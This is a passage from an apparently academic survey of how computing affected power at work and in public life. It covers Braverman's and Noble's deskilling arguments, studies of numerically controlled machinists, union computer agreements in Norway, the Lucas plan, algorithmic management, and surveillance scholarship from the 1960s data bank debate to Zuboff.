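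The reinforcement argument also conflicts with Mowshowitz's view that computing tended to centralize authority. If computing reinforces whatever arrangement exists, then a city with a weak manager and strong police and public works departments should end up with separate systems that keep those departments strong. Computing would then centralize authority in some cities and keep it divided in others.

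The evidence is limited because the researchers visited cities that already had computers, so they had to reconstruct earlier patterns of influence from people's memories. Officials may not notice or admit a gradual loss of influence. "Reinforcement" is also easy to find unless researchers identify the powerful group before they look at who benefited, since almost anyone who gains from a computer can look powerful afterwards. The Irvine researchers studied municipal governments, whose 1970s mainframes mostly handled billing, payroll and records, and did not study military uses such as the Pentagon's war games.

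The evidence from the cities best supports Weizenbaum's claim that the computer was a "conservative force." The cities had bought expensive new machines and mostly kept their old distribution of power. But Weizenbaum also claimed that institutions would have changed if the computer had not rescued them. Testing that would require finding similar cities without computers and seeing whether their governments changed more.

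## Labor scholarship: machines as a way to control work

In American city halls, computers mostly strengthened officials who were already strong, often without anyone planning it. Labor scholars thought private employers had a standing reason to plan for such a result. The most influential of these scholars, Harry Braverman, was a socialist who had worked as a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before he became a publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) traced employers' reason to what they buy when they hire someone.

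### Paying for hours

Following Karl Marx, Braverman argued that an employer who hires a worker buys "the power to labor over an agreed period of time" and still has to turn that power into actual work. By contrast, an employer who orders ten tons of steel can count on getting ten tons.

Suppose a machinist earns $120 for an eight-hour day, and each shaft he makes adds $12 to the value of the steel. He says a shaft takes 40 minutes. At that pace he makes 12 a day, which add $144, and the employer keeps $24 after paying him. If he could really make one in 30 minutes, he would finish 16, a third more, for the same wage. Those would add $192, and the employer would keep $72, three times as much as before.

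Marx called that share surplus value. He thought labor created all of it, so the employer exploited the worker by keeping it. Most economists reject this, partly because the lathe and the design of the shaft also contribute. But the problem of control arises whenever an employer pays by the hour and the worker knows better than the employer how long the job takes, whether or not Marx's theory of value is right.

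An employer can take control of a job by learning it himself and telling the worker how to do it. Braverman thought this was possible because people, unlike animals, can plan work for others to carry out. An engineer can design a shaft that somebody else will cut, but a spider can't think of a web and leave another spider to spin it. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management," had turned this separation into a system around 1900. He timed workers' movements, broke jobs into small steps and prescribed how to do each one. With those timings, the planning office would know that a shaft took 30 minutes even if the machinist said 40.

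Separating the two also saves on wages, as the mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. Suppose the machinist needs his skill only for the two hours of his eight-hour day that he spends planning and setting up. The employer can pay him $15 an hour for those two hours and pay somebody else $8 an hour to watch the lathe for the other six. The day's work now costs $78 instead of $120, even if nobody works any faster.

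Deskilling is the redesign of work so that knowledge and decisions pass from workers to managers or machines. Braverman thought capitalism pushed most jobs in this direction, including office jobs. The prevailing view at the time was that modern industry needed more and more skill. He noticed that some who held this view also reported that workers with more schooling were increasingly bored.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

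Braverman wrote about industry as a whole, while David Noble, a historian who taught at MIT, examined a single invention in detail. His *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, compared two ways of automating the machines that cut metal parts.

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated the first method in 1947 and called it record-playback. A machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made the machine repeat those movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Noble compared this to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance.

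The second was numerical control, which MIT developed with Air Force money. A programmer in an office worked out from a drawing of the part every movement the tool had to make, and recorded the movements as numbers on punched tape. Noble compared this to the Jacquard loom of 1804, which wove patterns from punched cards. The programmer had to foresee everything, so programming was slow and expensive, and someone still had to test the program on the machine and correct it.

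Both systems reduced the need for skilled labor. Holmes's boss described record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists," because once they had made the tape, cheaper workers could load the machine. But every new part needed a new tape, so under record-playback a firm would always depend on some machinists to make them, and on their union if they had one. Under numerical control, the firm could give that work to office staff.

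Manufacturers adopted numerical control rather than record-playback, which GE shelved after about 1949. Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked at GE as a publicist, drew on the record-playback project for his novel *Player Piano*.

### Why numerical control won

Noble thought managers preferred numerical control largely because it took decisions away from the shop floor. His best evidence is what GE engineers told him many years later. Earl Troup said that with record-playback the machinist kept control of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston said managers liked being able to write down what they wanted, with no need to "get your hands dirty, or argue." John Dutcher remembered that Bethlehem Steel had asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because its operators would finish only, say, eight rolls a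 day, whatever the company wanted.

GE's managers had recent reasons to care about this. In January 1946, 15,000 members of the electrical workers' union went on strike in Schenectady, and about two months later the company gave them a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Walkouts over demands for faster work continued for years, including some in the division where Holmes and Peaslee had their laboratory. Noble also cites a 1968 study that Erik Christenson did for the British trade unions. Christenson found that machinists kept control only where they programmed the machines themselves, by record-playback or other manual methods, but only six of the machines Christenson found used record-playback.

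Cost alone doesn't explain well why numerical control prevailed over record-playback. Record-playback needed no programmers and no computer. John Diebold of the Harvard Business School thought it suited small shops that made parts in short runs and rarely found automation worthwhile. Numerical control was expensive enough to need a sponsor. The military spent $62 million on its development alone, according to lecture notes on Noble's earlier essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design*.

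The Air Force's sponsorship is also the main rival explanation. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, some of which required a machine to move along five axes at once. No machinist could do that by hand, so there would have been nothing to record. Around 1949 GE accepted an order for numerical control worth several million dollars, which gave it a reason to drop its own recording system, which nobody had bought, even without any hostility toward machinists. Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor, built a very similar recording system in 1947 after rejecting punched tape as too expensive and complex. He had founded his company with $10,000 and couldn't compete with MIT's publicity.

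Record-playback had technical faults too. When a machinist used a template, the system copied the template's errors and added some of its own. Its roughly two hundred electronic tubes worried people who had to keep a factory running. Holmes said he had ideas for fixing several of the faults but no money to try them. GE also tried to sell the system only to companies that built machine tools, not to the shops that used them. Harry Palmer, Holmes's boss, thought the shops would have wanted it if they had known about it.

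Noble replies that human machinists could do more than 90 percent of metalworking, so the Air Force's needs can't explain why ordinary shops never got the choice. This is a good answer, but the Air Force could have shaped their choice indirectly, by paying for one technology until it was far ahead of the other.

Noble has no document from the time in which a manager rejects record-playback because of the union. He relies instead on the memories of engineers, who may have preferred to blame somebody else for the system's failure. Important Air Force records no longer existed when he began his research. He also reports that makers of industrial robots used record-playback for decades. This shows that the method worked, but it complicates his argument because it also shows that managers didn't reject the method everywhere as a threat to their authority.

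Noble shows that a desire for control was one of the reasons, and that engineers and managers discussed it openly. He doesn't show that it was the deciding reason, since military money might have produced the same result even if the machinists in Schenectady had all been compliant.

### Did machinists lose their skills?

If Braverman was right about the general trend, machinists should have become less skilled as numerical control spread. In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) used wage surveys to follow 57 machining jobs in the American machinery industry over thirty years. Average skill fell by 1 percent or didn't change significantly, depending on the measure. This contradicts both Braverman and those who predicted that the new machines would make shop work more skilled.

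An average skill grade can hide individual losses. If six machinists in a shop drop one grade while four rise a grade and a half, the average does not change. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, from the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes a similar split in the agency's 1984 case studies, where running a numerically controlled machine had become less challenging and maintaining one had become more so. A job can also stay in the same grade after someone else has taken over its most interesting decisions.

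Maryellen Kelley, a management scholar, asked more directly who did the programming. For *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at randomly sampled plants in 21 manufacturing industries. The type of machine and the market for the product didn't by themselves determine whether blue-collar workers could program. Workers had the most opportunity to program in small plants that belonged to small firms, even after she controlled for technology and market. In a related study, *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, she concluded that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control, which fits neither strict Taylorism nor the hope that automation would return control to workers.

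B. Kuttner, the president of a toolmaking company in Michigan, had already made a similar point against Noble in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, part of an exchange with James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book. Kuttner agreed that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting metal, but wrote that they owned fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Most of the others were in small job shops, where he thought the machinist had gone "from bee to architect." He was alluding to a passage of Marx, quoted by Braverman, in which the worst architect differs from the best bee because he imagines the building before he builds it. Kuttner sold this kind of work for a living, but Kelley's results for small plants support him. Fallows admired the book's history but doubted its suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

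These results weaken Braverman's argument more than Noble's, since Noble's main thesis was that technology leaves people a choice. But they suggest that a machine's design determines less than Noble implied, because different employers used the same kind of machine in different ways. By 1986 cheap microprocessors had also made it much easier to program a machine on the shop floor, so Kelley was studying different machines from the ones GE had chosen between forty years earlier.

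In a later study of productivity, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming, and that unionized plants were more efficient than others. If worker programming raised efficiency, some managers who kept programming in the office gave up output to keep control, as McCormick had with his molding machines. But efficiency might also lead to worker programming, since managers can more easily trust workers with the programs in a plant that already runs well.

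In *The Deskilling Controversy*, the sociologist Paul Attewell (1987) criticized the theory, evidence and methods behind the whole deskilling thesis, drawing partly on his own research. The problem with the methods shows up in any study of a dying craft. A historian who follows hand typesetters into the 1980s will certainly find deskilling, but will miss the people who learned to repair the computers, because they were never typesetters. To show that work in general has lost skill, the historian would have to count the new jobs as well as the old ones.

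### Why workers go along

Braverman deliberately said little about how workers feel or resist, and critics complained that he portrayed them as passive. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) describes how later scholars filled this gap. Andrew Friedman argued that besides close supervision, managers can also use "responsible autonomy," giving workers some discretion in the hope that they will use it to benefit the firm. Richard Edwards distinguished between personal control by a boss, control through machinery, such as the speed of an assembly line, and control through written rules and career ladders.

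The sociologist Michael Burawoy spent ten months in 1974 and 1975 as a machine operator in an engine plant near Chicago. The plant paid a bonus for output above a quota, and operators treated beating the quota as a game they called "making out." They traded tips, envied people with easy jobs and were annoyed with anyone who kept them waiting for tools. They rarely reported more than 140 percent of the quota, because they expected the company to raise it if they did. Burawoy came to play as hard as everyone else. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) he argued that playing such a game means accepting its rules, and that the operators' small victories over management therefore kept the plant running in management's interest.

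This explains why people work hard at jobs they supposedly find degrading, which Braverman's theory does not easily account for. It also shows that conception and execution are difficult to separate completely, since the operators used plenty of ingenuity that no planner had prescribed.

Burawoy's argument is hard to test because he can explain obedience as consent and minor rule-breaking as resistance that the game absorbs. A strike would be better evidence against him than an afternoon of slow work. His plant was also unionized and fairly secure, and workers with less to lose or more to fear may go along for much simpler reasons.

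### Losing control and losing the job

People often use "automation" for two different harms. A machinist who used to plan his cuts and now loads a tape has lost control of his work but still has a wage. If a plant needs half as many machinists, those it lays off lose their wages, even if those who stay have better jobs than before. Noble wrote mainly about the loss of control, while Wiener's letter to Reuther about an assembly line without employees concerned the loss of jobs.

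Economists have measured how computer-controlled machine tools affected productivity and employment. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries by how exposed their tools were to computer control between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries produced more per worker and employed fewer production workers. Some people who lost work in metal manufacturing moved to other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school. Union members were shielded from the job losses.

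Together with Keefe's results, this suggests that numerical control affected the number of machinists more than it affected the average skill of those who remained. It also shows that a union may save its members' jobs without winning them any say over the programs.

One plan can also cause both harms. Braverman describes a bank in Richmond, Indiana, that hired consultants to make its jobs more varied. Tellers sorted returned checks when the counter was quiet, and one worker said there was "never a dull moment." The bank also cut its staff from 123 to 104 and reduced the hours of some who remained. The remaining tellers may have liked the variety, but they gained no influence over how the bank treated them.

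### Norway: a say over the computer

Two attempts to use this kind of analysis to help workers began in the 1970s, and each dealt mainly with one of the two harms.

Kristen Nygaard, a Norwegian mathematician and computer scientist, helped create Simula, a programming language for simulating complicated systems such as factories. He came to worry that managers would use such tools to reorganize work at the employees' expense. From 1971 to 1973 he and Olav Terje Bergo worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union to find out what its members needed to know about the computer systems their employers were installing.

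The researchers first planned to write reports for the union's leaders, as was usual, but realized that a report would change little in a factory. So they decided that only actions the union took because of the project would count as results. Groups of members at several plants studied their own company's systems, such as production planning, and worked out what they wanted from management. The researchers wrote teaching material for these groups.

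The project won substantial formal gains, some of which lasted. In 1974 a local union signed an agreement with its employer on introducing computer systems, and in 1975 the national union and employer federations signed one for the whole country. Employers had to inform workers about new systems in language they could understand, before making the final decision, and workers could elect "data stewards" to represent them in these matters. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark.

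But these were rights to information and discussion, and the employer still chose the system. A data steward with a few hours a week and a vendor's technical manual to understand needs help that the agreement doesn't provide. Such rights were also easier to win in Norway in 1975, with strong unions and a sympathetic government, than they would have been in most other places.

### Lucas Aerospace: a plan for other products

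The workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that depended heavily on military orders, were trying to keep their jobs. Their shop stewards, the elected union representatives at each site, had formed a joint committee across the company's plants. One of its leading members was Mike Cooley, a design engineer who had seen computers change drafting work. Expecting more layoffs, the committee wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions to ask what else the workers could make with their skills. Only a handful answered, so the committee put the same question to the workers.

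The plan they published in 1976 proposed about 150 products, including heat pumps, kidney machines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. It also proposed remote-controlled machines for dangerous work, such as fighting fires or repairing undersea pipes. These machines would copy the movements of a skilled person who stayed at a safe distance. Like record-playback, they would extend a worker's skill and keep the worker necessary.

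The company rejected the plan, saying it would stick to the business it knew. The stewards could reasonably reply that this business was shrinking, but they hadn't shown that all 150 products would sell, and an employer is entitled to ask for that evidence. Their campaign probably delayed some layoffs, and supporters built a few prototypes, including the road-rail vehicle. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. He then worked for the Greater London Council's enterprise board, which set up workshops where residents could develop their own products. The title of his book about technology and work, *Architect or Bee?*, comes from the same passage of Marx.

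In his 2010 preface, Noble concluded from this period that alternative technologies do not by themselves change the relations between workers and employers, and will last only if those relations have already changed. The Norwegian agreements fit this view, since strong unions won them, and so does the fate of the Lucas plan. But Noble thanked Nygaard and Cooley in the book's acknowledgments, along with Weizenbaum and Langdon Winner. These critics knew one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

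Nygaard and Cooley were nonetheless technical people who had built or used the systems they worried about, and neither was mainly concerned with runaway machines.

### Software as the supervisor

Software can now do much of the work that clerks with stopwatches did in Taylor's planning office. This is usually called algorithmic management, which means using software to do some or all of a human manager's job, such as assigning tasks, monitoring people and rating them. In 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The survey covered tools used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. These uses are close to the functions of control that Edwards described in 1979.

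| Where | Firms that use at least one such tool |
|---|---|
| United States | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% |
| Japan | 40% |

Managers mostly said the tools improved their decisions, and often their own job satisfaction. Many also worried that it was unclear who was responsible when a tool got something wrong, that its reasoning was hard to follow, and that workers' health had too little protection.

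These figures measure how widespread the tools are, not how tightly they control workers. A bakery that makes its weekly rota with an app and a warehouse that times every movement of a worker's hands both count as users. The survey also asked managers, not the people they manage. If Braverman was right that the two groups have opposing interests, we would expect managers to be satisfied whatever the workers think. The managers' doubts are more informative than their satisfaction because they had less reason to report them.

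Qin and Cheon want researchers who design computer systems for workplaces to return to the labor process argument. They say these researchers have mostly studied "horizontal" relations among workers, such as how two nurses coordinate a shift, and have neglected "vertical" relations between workers and the employer who bought the system. A designer who makes a tool more efficient should ask who will get the time it saves. If nurses finish their notes 20 minutes sooner, they might get a longer break or one more patient, and the screen could look the same either way.

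This advice is useful even to a designer who doesn't accept Marx's theory of value, on which Qin and Cheon rely more than they need to. Their article reviews theory and earlier research. It doesn't measure how often "productivity" tools make work worse, and the findings of Keefe and Kelley show that the answer shouldn't be assumed.

A recent study by Myers also concerns machinists, in a plant that installed software to monitor its machines. The machinists could complain about the system and ask for changes, but they made no progress on the major issues of surveillance and access to data, because these would have required difficult changes to the program. The vendor later hired a product manager with experience in designing for users, who began visiting the shop floor. This gave the machinists a direct but infrequent way to reach the people who built the software. Nygaard's union had wanted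 a say before the employer chose the system, when such changes are easier to make.

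## Surveillance studies: records, sorting and the control of populations

Labor scholars studied monitoring by employers, whose identity workers at least know. Surveillance studies deals with organizations that keep records on whole populations, including many people who don't know the records exist. In the United States, the subject first caused public controversy in the mid-1960s, over a plan intended to help economists.

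### The data center that nobody built

In April 1965 a committee led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed that the federal government gather its statistics in a national data center. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not find out what existed. Edgar Dunn, who reviewed the plan for the Bureau of the Budget, thought the center had to link records as well as store them, so that a researcher could learn, say, whether people who took a training course earned more afterwards.

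Linking records made the plan useful but also frightening. To compare the trainees' earnings, someone has to match each trainee to a tax record. The researcher needs only the averages, but a clerk with the linked file could look up one trainee's income and medical bills. At hearings in the House of Representatives in July 1966, supporters of the plan could not explain how their center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers.

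Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the hearings, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by." The risks he listed were errors in the data, distortions from faulty equipment, misuse by staff or people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality. None involved a computer pursuing its own aims. The writer Vance Packard told the subcommittee that Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone seeking power. This shifts the fear from the deliberate pursuit of power toward domination by a system.

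The press was less measured. *Time* reported that Gallagher and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire." In the *Atlantic* in November 1967, the law professor Arthur Miller warned that a central computer might become "the heart of a government surveillance system" (reprinted in Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database*, 2008). According to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), the hearings treated the state as the main threat. The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015) describes how popular books of the decade also accused employers, hospitals, universities and marketers, before public anxiety focused on the "data bank."

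In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it. This victory was smaller than it looked, because a Senate survey begun in 1966 had found that federal agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, and stopping the center did not remove any of them.

### The committee that changed its mind

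In 1972 the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study automated records about people. Willis Ware, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, took over as chairman in 1973. The other members included Arthur Miller, Joseph Weizenbaum, two state legislators, several computer executives and people who ran welfare programs. In the preface to HEW's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, Ware wrote that probably most members had felt no urgency at first. Some trusted engineers to solve the problem with better access controls. They grew worried as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

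That is some evidence that people can come to fear a danger because of what they learn about it, whatever their profession. The evidence isn't strong, because the secretary had asked the committee to look for "harmful consequences" of record keeping, and a committee that looks for harm for a year will usually find some. Its members also considered whether computers might take over, but dismissed the idea in a few lines, saying they saw no evidence that anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" anything it was not programmed to take over.

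They were much more concerned that record-keeping systems could now affect people more easily than people could affect the systems. One of their examples was the National Driver Register, a federal list of drivers whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the register, an official in Illinois checking whether an applicant had lost his license elsewhere had to ask every other state, so officials asked only about applicants who looked suspicious. Once the register made searching easy, most states found it simpler to send in every application than to pick out the suspicious ones.

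The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which clerks reduced to about 500 probable ones. Three quarters of these were right, but the register wrongly connected the other 125 people a day with somebody else's lost license. States were supposed to treat a match only as a reason to look further, but at least one made the applicant prove that it was wrong. The committee called this kind of screening a "dragnet," meaning a systematic check of a whole population to find a few of its members. Easy searching was enough to make this happen, without anyone in Illinois becoming more hostile to drivers.

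A health agency's system on an Indian reservation in the Southwest was a harder case. It held lifelong medical records on some 14,000 people, many of them poor and seriously ill, and the committee did not think they would be better off without it. But when a patient came in about something else, a doctor could use the record to press him to take tests he had avoided. The committee imagined a patient with a history of emotional disorder who says he scratched his wrist on a rusty nail. It asked, without claiming to know, whether he was still as likely to go home with a bandage and a tetanus shot, or whether the doctor might commit him as a suicide risk.

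The committee proposed five principles of fair information practice:

1. Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records.
2. People can find out what is in their record and how an organization uses it.
3. People can stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
4. People can correct their records.
5. Organizations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and guard against misuse.

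Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covered the federal government's own files. Creative Computing's *How Much Privacy Should You Have?* (1976) gave Watergate much of the credit, since legislators had talked about privacy for years without doing anything. But in 1986 OTA, the technology office of Congress, concluded that federal agencies' use of new electronic methods had eroded the act's protections. The act did not explicitly cover computer profiling, for instance, or checking an applicant's statements against other databases before paying a benefit.

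The sociologist James Rule and three colleagues made a more basic objection in *The Politics of Privacy* (1980). An organization can follow rules of this kind and still keep a file on everyone. A file that people have corrected is even more useful for controlling them. The third principle limits this somewhat, but only for people who can refuse consent without losing a loan or a job.

### Two studies of the same files

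Alan Westin, a lawyer and political scientist at Columbia University, had helped raise the alarm with his book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He then directed a study for the National Academy of Sciences to find out what computers had really changed. He and Michael Baker published the results in 1972 as *Databanks in a Free Society*. The researchers examined 55 organizations in 14 sectors, all advanced users of computers for storing personal data.

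As Westin (2003) summarizes in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, he and Baker found that computers had not yet significantly changed how these organizations treated people's privacy. Processing and storing data was expensive, the software was limited, and organizations guarded their databases from one another as competitive assets. Westin and Baker expected costs to fall and software to improve by the late 1970s, and they called for privacy laws before that happened.

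Choosing advanced users was sensible, because if computers had not changed their habits, they had probably not changed anyone else's. The result is also more believable because Westin had warned the public five years earlier. He worked as a consultant to business and government, which might have inclined him to think well of them, but he disclosed the work and recommended legislation.

Rule's *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973) was more worrying. Rule studied in detail three British systems (police records, vehicle and driver licensing, and National Insurance) and two American ones (consumer credit reporting and the BankAmericard credit card). He assessed how close each came to an imaginary "total surveillance society," in which one system would watch and control everybody, using four measures: how much the files held, how centralized they were, how fast information moved through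 the system, and how many points of contact the system had with the people in its files.

A village shopkeeper who records his customers' debts has a small file that he can check in seconds, but he can refuse credit only at his own counter. A credit bureau reports a customer's unpaid debt to every shop that subscribes, so any of them can refuse him credit. Rule found that none of the five systems he studied was close to total surveillance, but all were gaining capacity. Britain, for example, was moving its vehicle records from local councils to a single computer center in Swansea.

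The two books disagree less than their tone suggests. Westin and Baker asked whether an organization treated people differently after it bought a computer. Rule asked how much control an organization's records gave it, and some of the systems he studied still relied heavily on paper. If a credit bureau applied the same rules in 1972 as in 1962 but held files on twice as many people, Westin and Baker would correctly report little change in its practices, and Rule would correctly report that it had more power. Rule's five cases can't show how common such growth was, though, because he chose systems that already dealt with huge numbers of people.

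Rule also explained the growth of these files without assuming that anyone meant harm. A bank that lends to strangers wants to know which of them will repay, and customers who always repay want the bank to know it too. But people who do mean harm can also use the files. Rule's later article *Infinite Discretion* gives the example of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from 1924 to 1972 and collected scandalous information about politicians. Six presidents waived the retirement rules to keep him.

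Public opinion followed the critics. Westin reports that 34 percent of Americans were concerned about threats to their privacy in 1970 and 64 percent in 1978. Yet in 1978 more than three quarters said they had never been the victim of an improper invasion of privacy, so most of those concerned can't have been reacting to personal experience.

### Five concepts

Scholars have since described surveillance in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a state wants to catch parents who give a false address to get their children into a better school district.

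The French philosopher Michel Foucault based his account of panoptic discipline in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) on a prison plan that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published in 1791. As Lyon explains in *The Electronic Eye*, Bentham's plan puts the guards in a central lodge with the cells around the edge, and uses lighting and blinds to keep prisoners from seeing whether anyone is watching. The prisoners' only sensible course is therefore to behave all the time. Nobody seems to have built a prison exactly to this plan, but for Foucault it showed how people who might be watched at any moment begin to supervise themselves, whoever is in the lodge. The state could get the same effect when checking pupils' addresses by announcing that inspectors will follow a few unnamed pupils home each month. Parents who lied about their address might withdraw their children, and honest parents might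 start saving their gas bills as proof, but only if they had heard about the inspectors.

Dataveillance lets the state look for suspects without a tip by comparing records, such as the addresses parents gave the schools and the addresses on their driver's licenses. Roger Clarke, the Australian information systems specialist who coined the word, distinguished the monitoring of a person already under suspicion from the mass monitoring of a group to find someone to suspect. He considered dataveillance technically and economically superior to the two-way television in Orwell's *1984*, which requires someone to watch.

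Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, studied what organizations do with people once they have data about them. In his "panoptic sort" (1993), an organization identifies people, puts them in classes and assesses what each class is worth to it. For example, the state might accept a homeowner's address at once but ask a renter for three documents. Gandy borrowed Bentham's word, but his sort can work on people who don't know they have been classified. It also doesn't require a central data bank. Gandy (1989) had already pointed out in *The Surveillance Society* that networks could create a virtually unified database from files on distant machines, which is roughly what Congress thought it had prevented in 1968.

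Philip Agre, who had trained in artificial intelligence at MIT, thought that describing surveillance as watching left something out. In "Surveillance and Capture" (1994) he described how organizations rearrange an activity so that a computer can record it, a process he called "capture." Analysts break the activity into standard units, with rules for combining them, and then get people to act in those units. In the school example, the state requires every child to have exactly one "primary residence," where the child sleeps at least four nights a week, and parents have to confirm it in an app every Sunday. A girl who had been spending alternate weeks with each of her divorced parents now spends four nights of every week with her father so that her parents can fill in the form truthfully.

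Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson, two Canadian scholars of crime and policing, introduced the idea of the "surveillant assemblage" in 2000. In an assemblage, separate systems that people connect piece by piece take information about a person from many places and reassemble it as a "data double." A company might sell the state a service that combines license records with electricity accounts, parcel deliveries and cameras that the police put up to find stolen cars. The state could use the service to check on schoolchildren, though nobody designed it for that, and closing one source would leave the rest running. Unlike Father Dubarle's governing machine, which had a best-informed player at its center, an assemblage needs no central player, so it is a form of systemic domination.

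Haggerty and Ericson also argued that such systems record groups that once escaped attention, including the rich. They do, but a lawyer and a cleaner can still expect different treatment when the databases are wrong, even if their families appear in the same number of them.

### Who pays for a false match

Suppose the state runs its match on a million pupils, of whom 1,000 really live outside their district. The program gives the right answer for 99 percent of these pupils and 99 percent of the rest.

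| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pupils who live outside the district | 990 | 10 |
| 999,000 pupils who live inside it | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The program flags 10,980 pupils, and only about 9 percent of them are real cases. A principal who hears that the match is 99 percent accurate may well conclude that nearly every family on the list is cheating, when ten out of eleven are honest. There are many false matches because there are so many honest pupils that even 1 percent of them is a lot of children.

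Clarke's distinction explains most of this. If the state had checked only 5,000 pupils whom teachers had some reason to suspect, and 500 of them were real cases, the same program would have produced 495 true matches and 45 false ones. It would also have missed the other 500 cheats, so a state that cares only about catching people has a reason to prefer checking everyone. If it does check everyone, a second, equally accurate check on the flagged pupils would cut the false matches from 9,990 to about 100. But this works only if the second check goes wrong for different reasons. A family that fails the match because its name isn't on a lease will fail again if the inspector asks to see a lease.

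The arithmetic so far doesn't show which honest families end up on the list. Suppose 199,000 of the honest pupils have living arrangements that the form handles badly, because they share a house with relatives, rent a room informally or have two homes. The program wrongly flags 4 percent of them, or 7,960, and about 0.25 percent of the other 800,000, or 2,030. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but a fifth of the honest pupils now account for four fifths of the errors. Agre's concept is useful here because these families' lives don't fit the units that the state chose to record.

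Being on the list by mistake is only an inconvenience until somebody has to correct it. If a clerk needs half an hour per pupil, checking the whole list takes 5,490 hours, or about three employees for a year. The state can hire them, or it can shift the work to the families by writing to each one that the child will lose the place unless the parents prove their address within ten days. Officials may be more tempted to send that letter when most of the recipients are renters than when many of them are judges.

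Gandy's panoptic sort therefore best explains who bears the errors, because it connects the class a person is put in with how much the organization cares about losing or offending that person. Foucault's idea of discipline explains little of this, since the honest families had no wrongdoing to stop. The assemblage helps explain why a mistake can persist after it has been corrected in one place. A mother may convince the school, but the company's copy still has her old address. HEW described the same problem with the FBI's computerized arrest records, where nobody could make sure that everyone who had seen an arrest would later learn how the case ended.

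Rule himself was once the subject of a false match. In *Your Papers Please*, the sociologist Gary Marx recounts how officials at a New York airport detained Rule after a drug-sniffing dog singled him out, apparently because the previous passenger in his seat had left traces of drugs. Rule published his account in 1993, twenty years after his book on surveillance.

### Zuboff and the power to steer

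Orwell and the congressmen of 1966 mostly feared the state. Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies had found a way to profit from surveillance. In her account, Google at first used data about people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, when investors wanted profits, it found that it could use the leftover data, which Zuboff calls "behavioral surplus," to predict which advertisements a person would click. Companies turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do and sell them to other businesses.

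Zuboff then argues, most controversially, that companies have a reason to move from predicting behavior to steering it. A prediction is worth more if it is more certain, and the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. One of her examples is the game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged businesses to become places in the game that players would walk to. She thinks steering people this way creates a new kind of power, whose holders don't care what people believe as long as they act as predicted.

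The writer Cory Doctorow replied in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff takes the companies' sales talk too seriously. Firms that sell advertising naturally claim great influence over customers. Doctorow thinks they are powerful mainly because they are monopolies, which leave people few alternatives.

Experiments mostly support Doctorow about the size of the effects. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked on them arrived through the ordinary search results instead. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had voted. People who saw the reminder were about 0.4 percent more likely to vote than people who saw no message. That is far from control over any one person, but the researchers estimated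 that the reminder led to some 340,000 additional votes. A company that showed it only to supporters of one party could decide a close election.

The objection therefore weakens Zuboff's claim about steering individuals but doesn't affect much of the rest of her argument. An insurer can raise a woman's premium because of a prediction without influencing her at all. Zuboff also presents the danger as a question of power more clearly than Haggerty and Ericson did, since she names the companies and says how they profit.

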